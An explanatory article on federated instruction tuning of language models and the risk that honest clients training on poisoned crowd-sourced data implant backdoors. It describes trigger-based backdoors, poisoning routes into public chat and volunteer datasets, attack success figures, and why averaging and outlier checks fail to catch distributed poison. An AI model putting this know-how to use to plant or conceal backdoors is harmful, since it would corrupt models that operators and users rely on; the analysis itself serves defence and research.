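# Federated instruction tuning of language models on unverified crowd-sourced data

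## How federated instruction tuning works and who can see the data

Federated instruction tuning lets several organisations train one language model together while each keeps its training examples to itself. Instruction tuning trains a language model further on pairs of an instruction and a desired response, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that does what people ask. In the federated version, each participant (a client) trains a copy of the model on its own examples and shares only the resulting change to the model. A coordinating party (the server) combines those changes without seeing the examples. Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023) were the first to combine federated learning with instruction tuning, in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*. Their approach was intended for people who will not hand over their conversations and companies that guard their instructions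 as trade secrets, such as drug makers whose instructions may describe new compounds.

Hospitals face the same problem more acutely, because privacy rules often stop them from pooling patient records. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with eight billion parameters to identify problems, treatments, tests and drugs in clinical notes, and to link them to details such as dosage. Three collections of notes stood in for three hospitals. On the linking task, scored from 0 to 1, models trained at a single site averaged 0.656 on the first site's test notes. The federated model scored 0.744, and a model trained on all the notes together scored 0.851. At the third site the figures were 0.778, 0.916 and 0.924. Federation therefore recovered a bit less than half of the benefit of pooling at the first site and nearly all of it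 at the third. This was a simulation, since the team needed access to all the notes to train the pooled model. Real hospitals would also face network failures, mismatched hardware and compliance rules.

### One round of training

A training example can be very short. One example in *OpenFedLLM* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a software framework for this kind of training, pairs a question asking for the full name of ICML, an AI conference, with the answer "International Conference on Machine Learning". In the hospital experiment, the instruction describes the task and includes text from a note, and the response is the answer a human annotator marked up.

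Training lowers a number, the loss, that measures how improbable the model finds the desired response. For an instruction x and a response made of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ, it is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each next token. The instruction serves only as context. Nothing in the formula measures whether the response is true or safe, so the model learns a bad response by exactly the same procedure as a good one.

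One round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends each participating client the current adapter, a small set of trainable parameters that sits on top of the shared model. The clients already hold the model itself.
2. Each client trains the adapter on its own examples for a set number of steps.
3. Each client sends back its update, the change that local training made to the adapter.
4. The server averages the updates, and the result gives the adapter for the next round.

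The number of rounds varies widely. Li and colleagues used two, while Zhao, Hu and Liu used 100 in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026). When the clients are phones rather than organisations, the server usually picks only some of them for each round, because many are offline or busy.

The averaging rule in step 4 is older than instruction tuning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it at Google for models that learn from data on phones, and named it federated averaging, or FedAvg. It weights each client by how many examples it holds:

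new adapter = (n₁/n) × P₁ + (n₂/n) × P₂ + … + (n_K/n) × P_K

Here P₁ is the adapter after training at client 1, n₁ is the number of examples client 1 holds, K is the number of clients in the round, and n is the total number of examples those clients hold. Because every client starts the round from the same adapter, averaging the adapters gives the same result as averaging the updates and adding that average to the old adapter.

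Take a clinic with 1,000 examples, a town hospital with 3,000 and a large hospital with 6,000. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose that local training raises one particular parameter by 0.50 at the clinic, lowers it by 0.10 at the town hospital and raises it by 0.20 at the large one. The shared parameter then moves by 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.14, where an unweighted average would have given 0.20. (The three sites of Li and colleagues were closer in size: their sentence counts of 4,260, 5,211 and 4,523 would give weights of about 30, 37 and 32 per cent.)

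Averaging affects how much bad data can change the shared model. If only the clinic pushes the parameter up by 0.50, the shared value rises by 0.05, but if all three clients do so, it rises by the full 0.50. Averaging therefore dilutes changes that come from one client but preserves those the clients have in common, including errors they all learned from similar bad examples. The server also can't verify the example counts used to set the weights, since it has no access to the datasets and must accept the number each client reports.

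It therefore matters how similar the clients' data is. The data is IID (independent and identically distributed) if it looks as though someone had shuffled all the examples and dealt them out. It is non-IID if the clients differ systematically, as real clients nearly always do. Zhang and colleagues imitated this by splitting a public set of instructions unevenly among ten clients, some of which had no examples of certain tasks. Such differences can reduce accuracy even without an attacker. When Li and colleagues added their third site, the federated model's score for finding entities in the first site's notes fell from 0.847 to 0.809. The score with pooled training also fell, from 0.856 to 0.840, so averaging is probably only part of the explanation. These differences also make bad data harder for the server to detect, because an odd update may simply come from a hospital with unusual patients.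 Much of the research avoids this complication. Zhao and colleagues, for example, ran their main experiments on IID data with ten clients.

### What the clients actually send

Few clients could retrain and transmit a whole language model every round. Most work in this area therefore uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft for non-federated training (*LoRA*, 2021).

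A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, the weight matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, which it builds by multiplying two much thinner matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer computes

output = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. It was 16 in the hospital experiment and 4 in that of Zhao and colleagues. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 cuts the number of trainable values from about 16.8 million to 131,072. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did before. Everything the clients teach it afterwards is stored in A and B. The operator can undo this training by removing BA, but that removes the useful training along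 with the harmful.

In the hospital experiment, the adapter had 41,943,040 parameters, about 0.5% of the full model's 8.03 billion. One copy of the adapter takes up roughly 0.16 GB, compared with about 30 GB for the full model. This is still the normal arrangement. *FISGuard* (2026), a paper on a privacy defence, describes the same weighting by local data size, and clients in its LoRA version also train and send only A and B.

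The server usually averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately. The resulting shared model only approximates the average of what the clients learned, because the product of two averages is not the average of the products. Suppose A and B are single numbers and two clients have equal weight. One client has A = 1 and B = 1, and the other has A = 3 and B = 3. Their corrections are 1 and 9, which average 5, but the server's separate averages are 2 and 2, which multiply to 4.

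### Backdoors and other damage

A poisoned example is a training example that someone wrote or altered to give the model a behaviour its trainers do not want. The behaviour researchers study most is the backdoor, in which the model learns to produce an attacker's chosen output when a trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise.

As a harmless example, suppose somebody adds a batch of gardening questions to the training data. Each question contains the word "marigold", and each has a sound answer that ends with "Happy Tuesday!" The trained assistant answers questions as well as it would have otherwise, but it adds the greeting when a question contains the trigger, "marigold". If a tester asks 200 new questions containing the trigger and 190 of the answers end with the greeting, the attack success rate is 95%. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model as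 holding two mappings, one from ordinary inputs to their proper outputs and one from any input with the trigger to the attacker's target. Triggers can be ordinary words, and Zhao, Hu and Liu tested "Firstly" as well as meaningless strings of letters.

Ordinary tests can detect a general loss of quality or safety more easily than a backdoor. A model trained on many wrong answers gives wrong answers to all sorts of questions, which an ordinary accuracy test will show. A model trained on unaligned data (harmful instructions with compliant, harmful responses) may comply with harmful requests however the user words them, and an ordinary safety test has a fair chance of catching that. The marigold model passes both tests unless a tester happens to use the trigger word. Researchers can compute an attack success rate because they planted the trigger themselves, but an operator who does not know the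 trigger cannot. A high rate in an experiment therefore shows how well the backdoor works but does not show whether anyone would have found it.

### Who can see what

Clients get their text from contributors, who may be employees, volunteers, paid crowd workers, users whose chats are logged, or publishers of datasets that a client downloads.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributor | What they wrote, and why | Usually, which clients will train on it |
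| Client | The text of its own examples; the shared adapter | Often, who wrote the examples; other clients' examples |
| Server | Each client's update and reported number of examples; the shared adapter | Any client's training examples, or who wrote them |

The table shows two separate gaps. The first is between contributor and client, where the client receives the text but often does not know who wrote it or why. This is hardly a problem for a hospital whose own staff annotated its notes, but it is a serious one for a firm that supplements its data with chat logs from the internet. The second gap is between client and server, where the server does not receive even the text. Closing one gap leaves the other open. Even if every client kept a perfect record of who wrote each example, the server could not confirm that the client had trained on those examples, and being able to read all the text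 would not tell the server who wrote it.

The server can still load a client's adapter into the model and test how the model behaves. In one version of their method, Li and colleagues had the server do this on five held-back records and give more weight to the clients that did well. But such a test covers only the behaviour the tester thought to try. The server could not test clients individually under secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the combined update.

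Updates can also reveal something about the text. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that, for one simple type of model, the non-zero entries in an update show exactly which words a user typed. Adapters leak less because they are small, and according to *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026), older reconstruction attacks fail on them, although the paper still treats recovery of training text from updates as a real threat. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) report that a server that tampers with the training procedure can accurately recover both text and images. Li and colleagues assume a server that follows the rules but may try to infer clients' data, and they tested adding random noise to the updates to protect against this. The largest amount they tested lowered accuracy scores by about 5%, and they claim no formal privacy guarantee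 for it. Clients' privacy therefore depends partly on the server following the rules. A server that reconstructed clients' records to check for poisoned data would defeat their reason for joining.

Different attackers exploit the two gaps. A malicious client can exploit the server's inability to see its data. Because it controls its own training, it can choose harmful data, distort the update before sending it or overstate its number of examples. A malicious contributor needs no access to the training and relies on clients not knowing that the text they pick up is harmful. Those clients follow the procedure and send the true result of training on their data. Zhao and colleagues call them affected clients, and in their experiments the server and every client are honest.

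Suppose that 50 of the clinic's 1,000 examples are poisoned and that the two hospitals have none. The poison ratio is 5% at the clinic but only 0.5% across all 10,000 examples. Throwing out the clinic's update would also throw out the contribution of its 950 good examples. But the clinic has every reason to help, and it would run a working filter on its data if somebody gave it one. *ProtegoFed* relies on this willingness. A malicious client could instead skip the filter and report that it had run it.

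## Where the instruction data comes from and how bad data gets in

A client with too few examples can add public ones, but most public instruction data comes from people the client cannot identify. Some of it comes from chat service logs, some from volunteers and paid workers who wrote examples, and some from language models. In each case, it matters who could contribute, whether anyone checked the examples, and whether the published data still links each example to its author.

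### Logs of real chats

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Visitors needed no account, but they agreed to a data-sharing notice and confirmed this in a pop-up before chatting. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the team gathered just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

The team removed names, phone numbers and other personal details but left toxic content in, partly so that others could study it. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.46% of user turns and 6.58% of chatbot turns. Both detectors flagged only 3.73% of user turns, and when the team read turns that just one had flagged, most were toxic. A client that ran only one of these tools would therefore miss many toxic turns. The totals are also a poor guide to how much dangerous advice the logs contain,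 because 88.51% of the user turns that OpenAI's detector flagged were sexual.

The chatbot's replies matter more for training than the user's messages, because the loss depends on the replies. A harmful question is a useful safety example if the chatbot refuses to answer, but unaligned data if it answers helpfully. Many WildChat users pasted in jailbreak prompts from the internet, which are written to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. The most common one occurs 3,903 times, from 211 users, and at least one detector flagged the chatbot's reply in about 62% of those cases.

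*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected on a free website that required no registration. The team tried to remove conversations that contained personal information, but tagged unsafe conversations rather than deleting them and deliberately applied no quality filter. The tags cover 54,427 conversations, about 5%, and the team expects the true share to be higher because the tagging tool misses harmful text. Some of the models had no safety training. Of the 490,712 conversations with Vicuna-13B, the site's default model, 13,463 contain a reply that the tool flagged.

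WildChat keeps more information about its users than LMSYS-Chat-1M does. Each WildChat conversation includes the user's country and state, some browser details and a hashed IP address, a scrambled code that stays the same each time the same address appears. A record in LMSYS-Chat-1M has a conversation ID, the model's name, the text, and tags for language and safety, but nothing that links two conversations by the same person. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people's chat habits form, uses WildChat and describes LMSYS-Chat-1M's metadata as limited.

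Even a hashed IP address is weak evidence of who wrote something. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release. They discarded addresses that appeared in more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations, because these probably belonged to shared networks. They found that 39% of the whole dataset was "templated", meaning that at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters. One template, which sets up a chatty character for a gaming group, accounts for 200,698 conversations. Somebody had probably connected an app to the free service. Although this was not an attack, it shows that automated traffic can add huge numbers of near-identical conversations to a well-known public dataset.

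### Volunteers and paid workers

Aya, a project of the Cohere For AI research community, asked fluent speakers to write instructions and answers in their own languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,997 people in 119 countries registered with a Discord or Google account, and that the project produced 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Volunteers also edited and rated each other's work, and a leaderboard showed everyone's quality score.

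The team released every original example in languages with at least 50 contributions, whatever its ratings. One person misunderstood the task and made 3,684 contributions in three languages with an extract of text in place of the instruction, which gives an idea of how much bad data a single account can add. The problem is worse in languages with few volunteers. In 12 languages, five or fewer people contributed everything. In Zulu and Sindhi, one person wrote and edited every example, so almost nobody would be able to notice if someone tried to corrupt a model's Sindhi.

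Aya does include an ID for each annotator. The ID doesn't establish who the annotator is, but it lets a client delete everything from one account after discovering a problem, which is impossible with LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The German non-profit LAION began a similar effort, OpenAssistant, in 2022, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages from more than 13,500 volunteers, along with 461,292 quality ratings, or nearly three per message. Zhao, Ren and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on both OpenAssistant and WildChat, and it flagged 0.53% of user turns in OpenAssistant and 6.05% in WildChat. The ratings may explain part of the gap. Another part is probably that people behave differently when they are helping to build a dataset than when they want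 something from an anonymous chatbot.

Paid crowds are usually smaller, and whoever pays them has some idea who they are. Zheng and colleagues count 143 people behind Anthropic's public collection of 338,704 conversations on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each person accounts for almost 2,400 conversations on average, so one dishonest worker could still do a lot of damage.

### Downloads and text written by models

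Many clients would download a dataset that somebody else had assembled, and never deal with contributors. One such dataset is LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Vicuna-13B, a widely used open chatbot, produced the replies in almost half of the data. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Vicuna's makers fine-tuned it on conversations from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their chats. A client that trains on Vicuna's replies is therefore learning indirectly from whatever people chose to post on ShareGPT.

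Language models wrote most of the text in other datasets. A language model generated the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, and GPT-4 generated those in its successor, Alpaca-GPT4. These datasets usually record which model wrote the text, whereas LMSYS-Chat-1M does not name its users. They also look very clean, and the moderation tool flagged only 0.01% of Alpaca's instructions. But such tools check for offensive or dangerous language, so they would not flag a gardening question with a sound answer and "Happy Tuesday!" at the end.

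Model-written text also turns up where a client might not expect it. Hicke and Tomlinson found 44,020 conversations in WildChat-4.8M that came from one template asking the chatbot to generate synthetic data. Machine translation can also spread bad data. Singh and colleagues translated 19 existing datasets into 101 languages for a larger companion to the Aya dataset, so a bad example in one of the originals could reappear in a hundred languages, although translation might well destroy a trigger that depends on a particular word.

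Anyone who downloads a dataset is trusting the uploader as well as the author. *OpenFedLLM*, by Ye, Wang and colleagues, takes its programming examples, the CodeAlpaca dataset, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. The account hosting that copy does not bear the name of the dataset's author, Chaudhary, though there is no reason to think that anyone altered the data.

The best-known audit of this kind of record-keeping is *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), in which lawyers and machine learning researchers traced more than 1,800 fine-tuning datasets back to their sources, creators and licences. On popular hosting sites, they found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. A 2024 follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than 33% had restrictive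 licences, yet more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. Neither audit looked for poisoned examples, and an example with the wrong licence may be harmless, but a hosting page that gets the licence wrong is a poor guide to who wrote the text.

### From public collections to federated clients

Researchers can't easily study real clients' private data, so they simulate clients using these public collections. *FedLLM-Bench* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2024) turns each contributor to Aya, WildChat and a smaller release from Chatbot Arena into a client. Chatbot Arena is a site where volunteers compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

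| Dataset | One client is | Minimum examples per client | Clients | Total examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fed-Aya | One annotator ID | 100 | 38 | 25,513 |
| Fed-ChatbotIT (from Chatbot Arena) | One user ID | 10 | 237 | 6,166 |
| Fed-WildChat | One IP address | 200 | 100 | 52,703 |

This is more realistic than shuffling one dataset, since the clients differ in language, interests and amount of data. It has some odd features as a model of how bad data spreads. The filters the team describes check the number of examples, not their content. In Fed-ChatbotIT, the same unverified user wrote the question and chose the response by voting for it.

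Fed-WildChat keeps only IP addresses with at least 200 examples, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson excluded addresses with more than 161 conversations as probable shared networks. The two teams used different releases of WildChat and may have counted differently, but it seems likely that some of Fed-WildChat's 100 "clients" are offices, VPNs or scripts rather than people.

In *OpenFedLLM*, Ye, Wang and colleagues divided the data in two other ways. In some experiments, they split a single downloaded dataset at random, for example 20,000 examples from Alpaca-GPT4 among 20 clients. In others, they gave each client a different dataset. In one of these, four clients had 5,000 examples each, on general instructions, mathematics, programming and finance respectively. *FederatedScope-LLM* (2023), an earlier software package, divided CodeAlpaca by programming language, so one client might have only Java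 exercises and another only Python.

How examples are divided among clients matters a great deal for any test of poisoned data. Suppose that 100 of 20,000 examples are poisoned, a total poison ratio of 0.5%. If all 100 come from the one dataset that 20 clients share at random, each client gets about five, and every client is an affected client with a poison ratio of roughly 0.5%. If they all come from the programming dataset in the four-client experiment, that client's poison ratio is 2% and the other three clients have no poisoned examples. In FedLLM-Bench, all of a bad contributor's examples go to the client that represents that contributor, so the client looks much like a malicious client even if it follows the procedure. Real organisations that add the same popular downloaded dataset to their own records would be closer to the random split, at least for the downloaded data.

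### Ways in, and what they cost

The most direct way for an attacker to add bad data is to join an open project and submit examples, which lets them control both the instruction and the response. In Aya, reviewers might have given a strange example a low rating, but that would not have kept it out of the dataset.

Chatting with a service that publishes its logs is even easier, but the user writes only the prompts and has to get the chatbot to produce the answers. Zhao, Hu and Liu show a ChatGPT conversation in which the user first asks for a link to appear in answers to questions containing words such as "Firstly", and the chatbot then adds one. The full conversation makes clear why the link is there. But if a dataset builder splits conversations into separate question-and-answer pairs, that explanation is lost, leaving a poisoned example with an ordinary word as its trigger. The paper doesn't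 show that such an exchange has reached a published dataset.

An attacker could also upload a dataset, or an altered copy of a popular one, and wait for clients to find it. This gives the attacker complete control over the content, but getting people to use it is difficult.

Finally, an attacker can change material after a dataset has listed it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Some huge collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve something else. The team calculated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of either of two such collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M. They also described how an attacker could make a bad edit to Wikipedia just before one of its periodic snapshots,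 so that the edit stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverses it. Instruction datasets normally contain the text itself, so buying expired domains would not work against them. But a publisher can still replace the files, so a client that checks a dataset and later downloads it again may get different examples.

Zhao, Hu and Liu write that adversaries can inject poisoned data for no more than $100, citing this paper and *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* by Alber and colleagues (2025). Alber and colleagues studied the large text collections used for pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. When they replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, the resulting model made more harmful medical statements. Generating the 2,000 fake articles for one such experiment cost $5, and they estimated that the 40,000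 needed for a model trained on as much text as Llama 2 would cost under $100.

Neither figure measures the cost of attacking an instruction dataset. Carlini and colleagues priced web domains for image collections. Alber and colleagues priced the writing of false articles, but they inserted the articles into the training data themselves, so their figure leaves out the work of getting a real dataset to include them. Attacking instruction data could easily cost less, since WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M were free to use and adding a conversation took only time. It could also cost more, depending on how many examples a backdoor needs and how many survive when somebody selects a subset for training. The "$100" in the federated literature should not be treated as a measurement of this cost.

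### Projects that train on contributed data

Zhao, Hu and Liu also mention OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft as companies that use crowd-sourced or user-generated text for instruction tuning. These are examples of training on text from strangers, but not of federated training. A chat company that collects conversations on its own servers may not know who wrote something or why, but it can read, search and delete the text, whereas the server in federated training cannot see the text at all.

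Collective-1 has both problems. It is a joint project of Flower Labs, which makes a popular open-source framework for federated learning, and Vana, a network through which people pool their personal data and receive a share in the resulting models. Winn reports in the MIT News article *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* that Vana has more than a million users and over 20 active data pools. Users export their data from platforms such as Reddit, upload it to an encrypted wallet and decide which models may use it. More than 140,000 users contributed Reddit data to one model that generates Reddit posts.

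When Vana announced Collective-1 in March 2025, it described the plan as a "user-owned foundation model" and gave no results. The following month, *Wired* reported that Vana and Flower had built a first version with seven billion parameters, using both private and public data. Flower's guide to the arrangement treats each data pool as a client and says the server should ideally run inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that protects the computation from the machine's owner. This protects the updates but does not stop users from uploading false or poisoned data. The guide lists "data discrepancies" as a challenge because users upload all the data, but it does not describe a check on what they upload.

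Paying contributors makes bad data harder to keep out. The guide suggests paying them either for how much data they add or for how much their data improves the model. Paying for quantity rewards people who invent data. Paying for improvement is better, but a backdoor doesn't change the model's ordinary performance, so poisoned examples could still earn money if they also taught the model something useful. Even proof that an archive came from Reddit would not rule out poisoning, since an attacker can write poisoned posts on a genuine account.

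The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* asks contributors for more information. Anyone proposing a dataset has to describe its origin, ownership, licence and quality, and state whether it contains personal information and what others may use it for. The AI Alliance is a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, and through Tapestry it aims to train large shared models across institutions and countries, in both pretraining and later tuning. On 1 September 2026 it announced the project's first result, in which four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging only model weights.

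This should catch honest mistakes, such as a partner offering data it has no right to use. The partners so far are also identifiable institutions with reputations to lose, which is an advantage over an anonymous chat page. But the AI Alliance wants partners to share the description and keep the data, so the coordinators cannot compare the two. A partner that unknowingly downloaded poisoned examples would fill in the form in good faith. The data-governance requirements were still at version 0.1 in September 2026, and the project aims to turn them into a framework that partners can sign by November.

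## The view that honest clients with poisoned data are the main danger

Most research on backdoors in federated learning assumes that a few clients are malicious. Zhao, Hu and Liu think this misses a more widespread threat when clients train on text from strangers. In their scenario, honest clients train on data that contains poisoned examples, and each client may have only a few. But if the poisoned examples all teach the same rule, every affected client shifts the shared model in the same direction, and averaging doesn't cancel the shift.

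*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning attacks, reports that a basic backdoor attack fails in federated learning. If one client trains a backdoored copy of the model and submits it, averaging over many users weakens its update too much. Malicious clients therefore need more elaborate methods, such as keeping the size and variance of an update within normal limits to get past statistical checks. Someone who contributes bad text doesn't need these methods if the text reaches enough clients.

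The threat would also be hard to notice. Servers usually identify suspicious clients by looking for outliers, and there may be none when most clients have data poisoned in the same way.

### What the experiments found

Zhao, Hu and Liu simulated ten clients training over 100 rounds on two public sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions. They used two open seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. They planted either an ordinary word or a meaningless string of letters as the trigger. An ordinary word is less convenient for an attacker because innocent users will sometimes set it off, but it is also harder to find by searching the data because many clean examples contain it.

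When 10% of each client's data was poisoned, the attack success rate ranged from about 93% to 99.5%, depending on the model, the questions and the trigger. At 2%, it was still above 70%. The models' accuracy on ordinary questions barely fell, and the robust aggregation rules tested did not stop the attack.

The team also varied the number of affected clients. With one affected client out of ten, the attack success rate was under 1%, which fits the older view that averaging protects the model from a single bad update. With four, it was over 60%, so the protection disappears before a majority of clients are affected.

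The main result does not depend on these two sets of questions. In *ProtegoFed*, which shares authors with this work, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data at each of 25 clients. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack, though the lowest success rate was 21%.

All of these experiments use poisoned examples with the same trigger and target output at different clients. If one client's data taught the model to add a link after "Firstly" and another's taught it to add a greeting after "marigold", the two would not reinforce each other. Ten organisations are unlikely to pick up the same trigger and target output by chance, so the even spread of poisoned examples in these experiments is a reasonable model only of clients that share a source of data.

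### Why a shared push survives averaging

Suppose, for example, that four clients hold the same kind of poison, which raises one adapter parameter by 0.02 at each of them. Their other data moves the same parameter by 0.10, −0.08, 0.06 and −0.09, so they send changes of 0.12, −0.06, 0.08 and −0.07. Two of these changes are negative, and nobody looking at the four would suspect a common push of 0.02. But their average is 0.0175, which is close to that shared push.

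These four variations cancel unusually well. In general, if K clients have independent variations of typical size s, the variation in the average has a typical size of

s / √K

With s = 0.10, the variation in the average update is about 0.032 for ten clients and 0.01 for a hundred, while the shared push stays at 0.02. The push is a fifth of the variation in a single update, about 0.6 of the variation in the average of ten, and twice the variation in the average of a hundred. Adding clients therefore makes things worse for the operator if the new clients hold the same poison.

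If only one of the ten clients is affected, averaging reduces its push from 0.02 to 0.002, much smaller than the remaining variation of 0.032. The 2020 survey addresses this case.

Real clients' variations are not fully independent, because the clients train on similar tasks. Averaging preserves the useful part of the training because the clients have it in common, and it preserves the backdoor for the same reason. Federated learning would not work if averaging removed what the clients had jointly learned, so the operator cannot fix the problem simply by averaging more.

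### The Backdoor Signal-to-Noise Ratio

Zhao, Hu and Liu turn this idea into a measure, which they call the Backdoor Signal-to-Noise Ratio. It is meant to track how strongly the backdoor stands out from everything else in the clients' updates as training goes on. In simplified form, the calculation has four steps:

1. Treat each client's update uₖ as the sum of a task part and a backdoor part, uₖ = tₖ + bₖ. For an unaffected client, bₖ is zero.
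2. Estimate the backdoor direction. Nobody can observe bₖ directly, but if the clients' clean data is similar, their task parts are similar too. Subtracting the average update of the unaffected clients from the average update of the affected ones therefore leaves roughly the backdoor part. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction, d.
3. Project each update onto d, which gives a single number for how far that client pushes the model in the backdoor direction.
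4. Divide the size of the backdoor push along d by the size of the clients' ordinary variation along d.

In a simple example, an adapter has two parameters and there are four clients. The two affected clients send (1.0, 0.3) and (1.2, 0.5), and the two unaffected clients send (1.0, −0.1) and (1.2, 0.1). The group averages are (1.1, 0.4) and (1.1, 0.0). They differ only in the second parameter, so d = (0, 1), and the projections are 0.3, 0.5, −0.1 and 0.1. The groups are 0.4 apart, and each client is 0.1 from its group's average. The ratio is therefore 4, and the backdoor stands out clearly.

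Over the 100 rounds, the ratio rises, peaks and then decays. It rises because the affected clients' updates push the model in the same direction while it learns the rule. It decays because, once the model reliably gives the attacker's output, the loss on the poisoned examples is already low and training on them changes little. A low ratio late in training may therefore mean that the model has already learned the backdoor, not that it is recovering. Someone who joined at round 90 and measured only the current updates could conclude that nothing was wrong.

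The ratio is also highest when about half of the clients are affected. It would be a mistake to read this as the most dangerous arrangement, because attack success was higher with every client affected than with four out of ten. At least part of the peak probably comes from how the comparison works. The random error in a difference between two group averages depends on

√(1/m + 1/(K − m))

where m is the number of affected clients. With ten clients, this is smallest when m is 5, and it is about 1.7 times as large when m is 1. Two equal groups simply give the clearest comparison. When m is 10 there is no unaffected group left, so the subtraction in step 2 is impossible in exactly the case where the attack works best.

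The estimated direction d may also reflect differences between the clients other than the backdoor, since any two groups of clients differ somewhat. If the affected clients also happened to be the children's hospitals, d would partly represent paediatrics. Even without poison, dividing the clients into two arbitrary groups would give some direction and some ratio, which would make a good baseline for the reported values.

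More importantly, step 2 requires knowing which clients are affected. A researcher knows this in an experiment because they planted the poison. A real server does not, and knowing it would solve most of the server's problem. The ratio can therefore help diagnose an experiment but cannot serve as a detector. It still helps explain why a backdoor that is barely visible in each update can dominate the average.

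### Does spreading the poison help the attacker?

Zhao, Hu and Liu emphasize that the poison is distributed. But adding affected clients usually adds poison too, so the larger amount of poison alone could explain a rise from under 1% to over 60%. Isolating the effect of distribution requires comparing arrangements with similar total poison ratios.

| Arrangement (ten clients) | Total poison ratio | Attack success rate |
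| --- | --- | --- |
| One affected client | 1% | Under 1% |
| Four affected clients | 4% | Over 60% |
| All clients, 2% each | 2% | Above 70% |
| All clients, 10% each | 10% | About 93% to 99.5% |

The totals in the first two rows assume that clients are equal in size and that each affected client has a poison ratio of 10%, the figure Zhao and colleagues give in *ProtegoFed* for the same kind of experiment.

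On these figures, poison seems to work better when it is spread evenly across clients. Spread this way, 2% poison worked about as well as, or better than, 4% concentrated in four clients. Concentrating 2% in two clients would presumably have worked less well than 4% in four.

The arithmetic of averaging does not predict any such advantage. Suppose ten clients have 1,000 examples each, 200 of the total are poisoned, and each client takes one small training step on all its data before the server averages. If one client has all 200, they make up 20% of its data, and the client has a weight of 0.1, so the poisoned examples have a weight of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 in the averaged update. If each client has 20, they make up 2% of the data everywhere and their total weight is again 0.02, so placement makes no difference in this simple case.

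Any advantage from spreading the poison across clients must therefore come from the many steps clients take between averages. A client with many poisoned examples plausibly learns the backdoor rule quickly, after which its loss on those examples drops and its remaining steps add little. Ten clients with a few poisoned examples each would learn the rule more slowly and keep strengthening it for more steps. When the poison is concentrated in one client, the others may also partly undo the backdoor each round by training on clean data.

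This explanation is sensible, but the evidence for the advantage is weak because it comes from comparing points on different graphs. The 2% result also looks less secure because Zhao and colleagues write in *ProtegoFed* that at about 2% the model only "begins to exhibit" backdoor behaviour. If the attack success rate at 2% can be that much lower with other questions and more clients, the ordering in the table could easily reverse. A direct test would keep the total share of poisoned data at 2% and place it all in one, two, five or ten clients, with poison ratios of 20%, 10%, 4% and 2% respectively, and repeat each setup several times.

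An amount of poisoned data that works when concentrated in several clients will probably work about as well when spread over all of them, so spreading it probably doesn't protect the operator. It will also be harder to trace to anyone, which probably matters more to the attacker than any extra attack success.

### Where the poison would come from

The view also needs a reason to think that real datasets contain this kind of poison. Zhao, Hu and Liu give one reason that applies to triggers an attacker inserts and another that applies to "natural" triggers, by which they mean features already in the data that can act as triggers.

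For inserted triggers, they cite the ChatGPT conversation in which the chatbot adds a link because the user asked for one. This shows only that a chatbot can follow an instruction from earlier in the same conversation, as it is supposed to. The conversation did not change the model's parameters, and a new chat without the instruction would not produce the link. An attacker could use such conversations to produce poisoned examples, but each supplies only a handful, so the attacker would need many of them with the same trigger and link.

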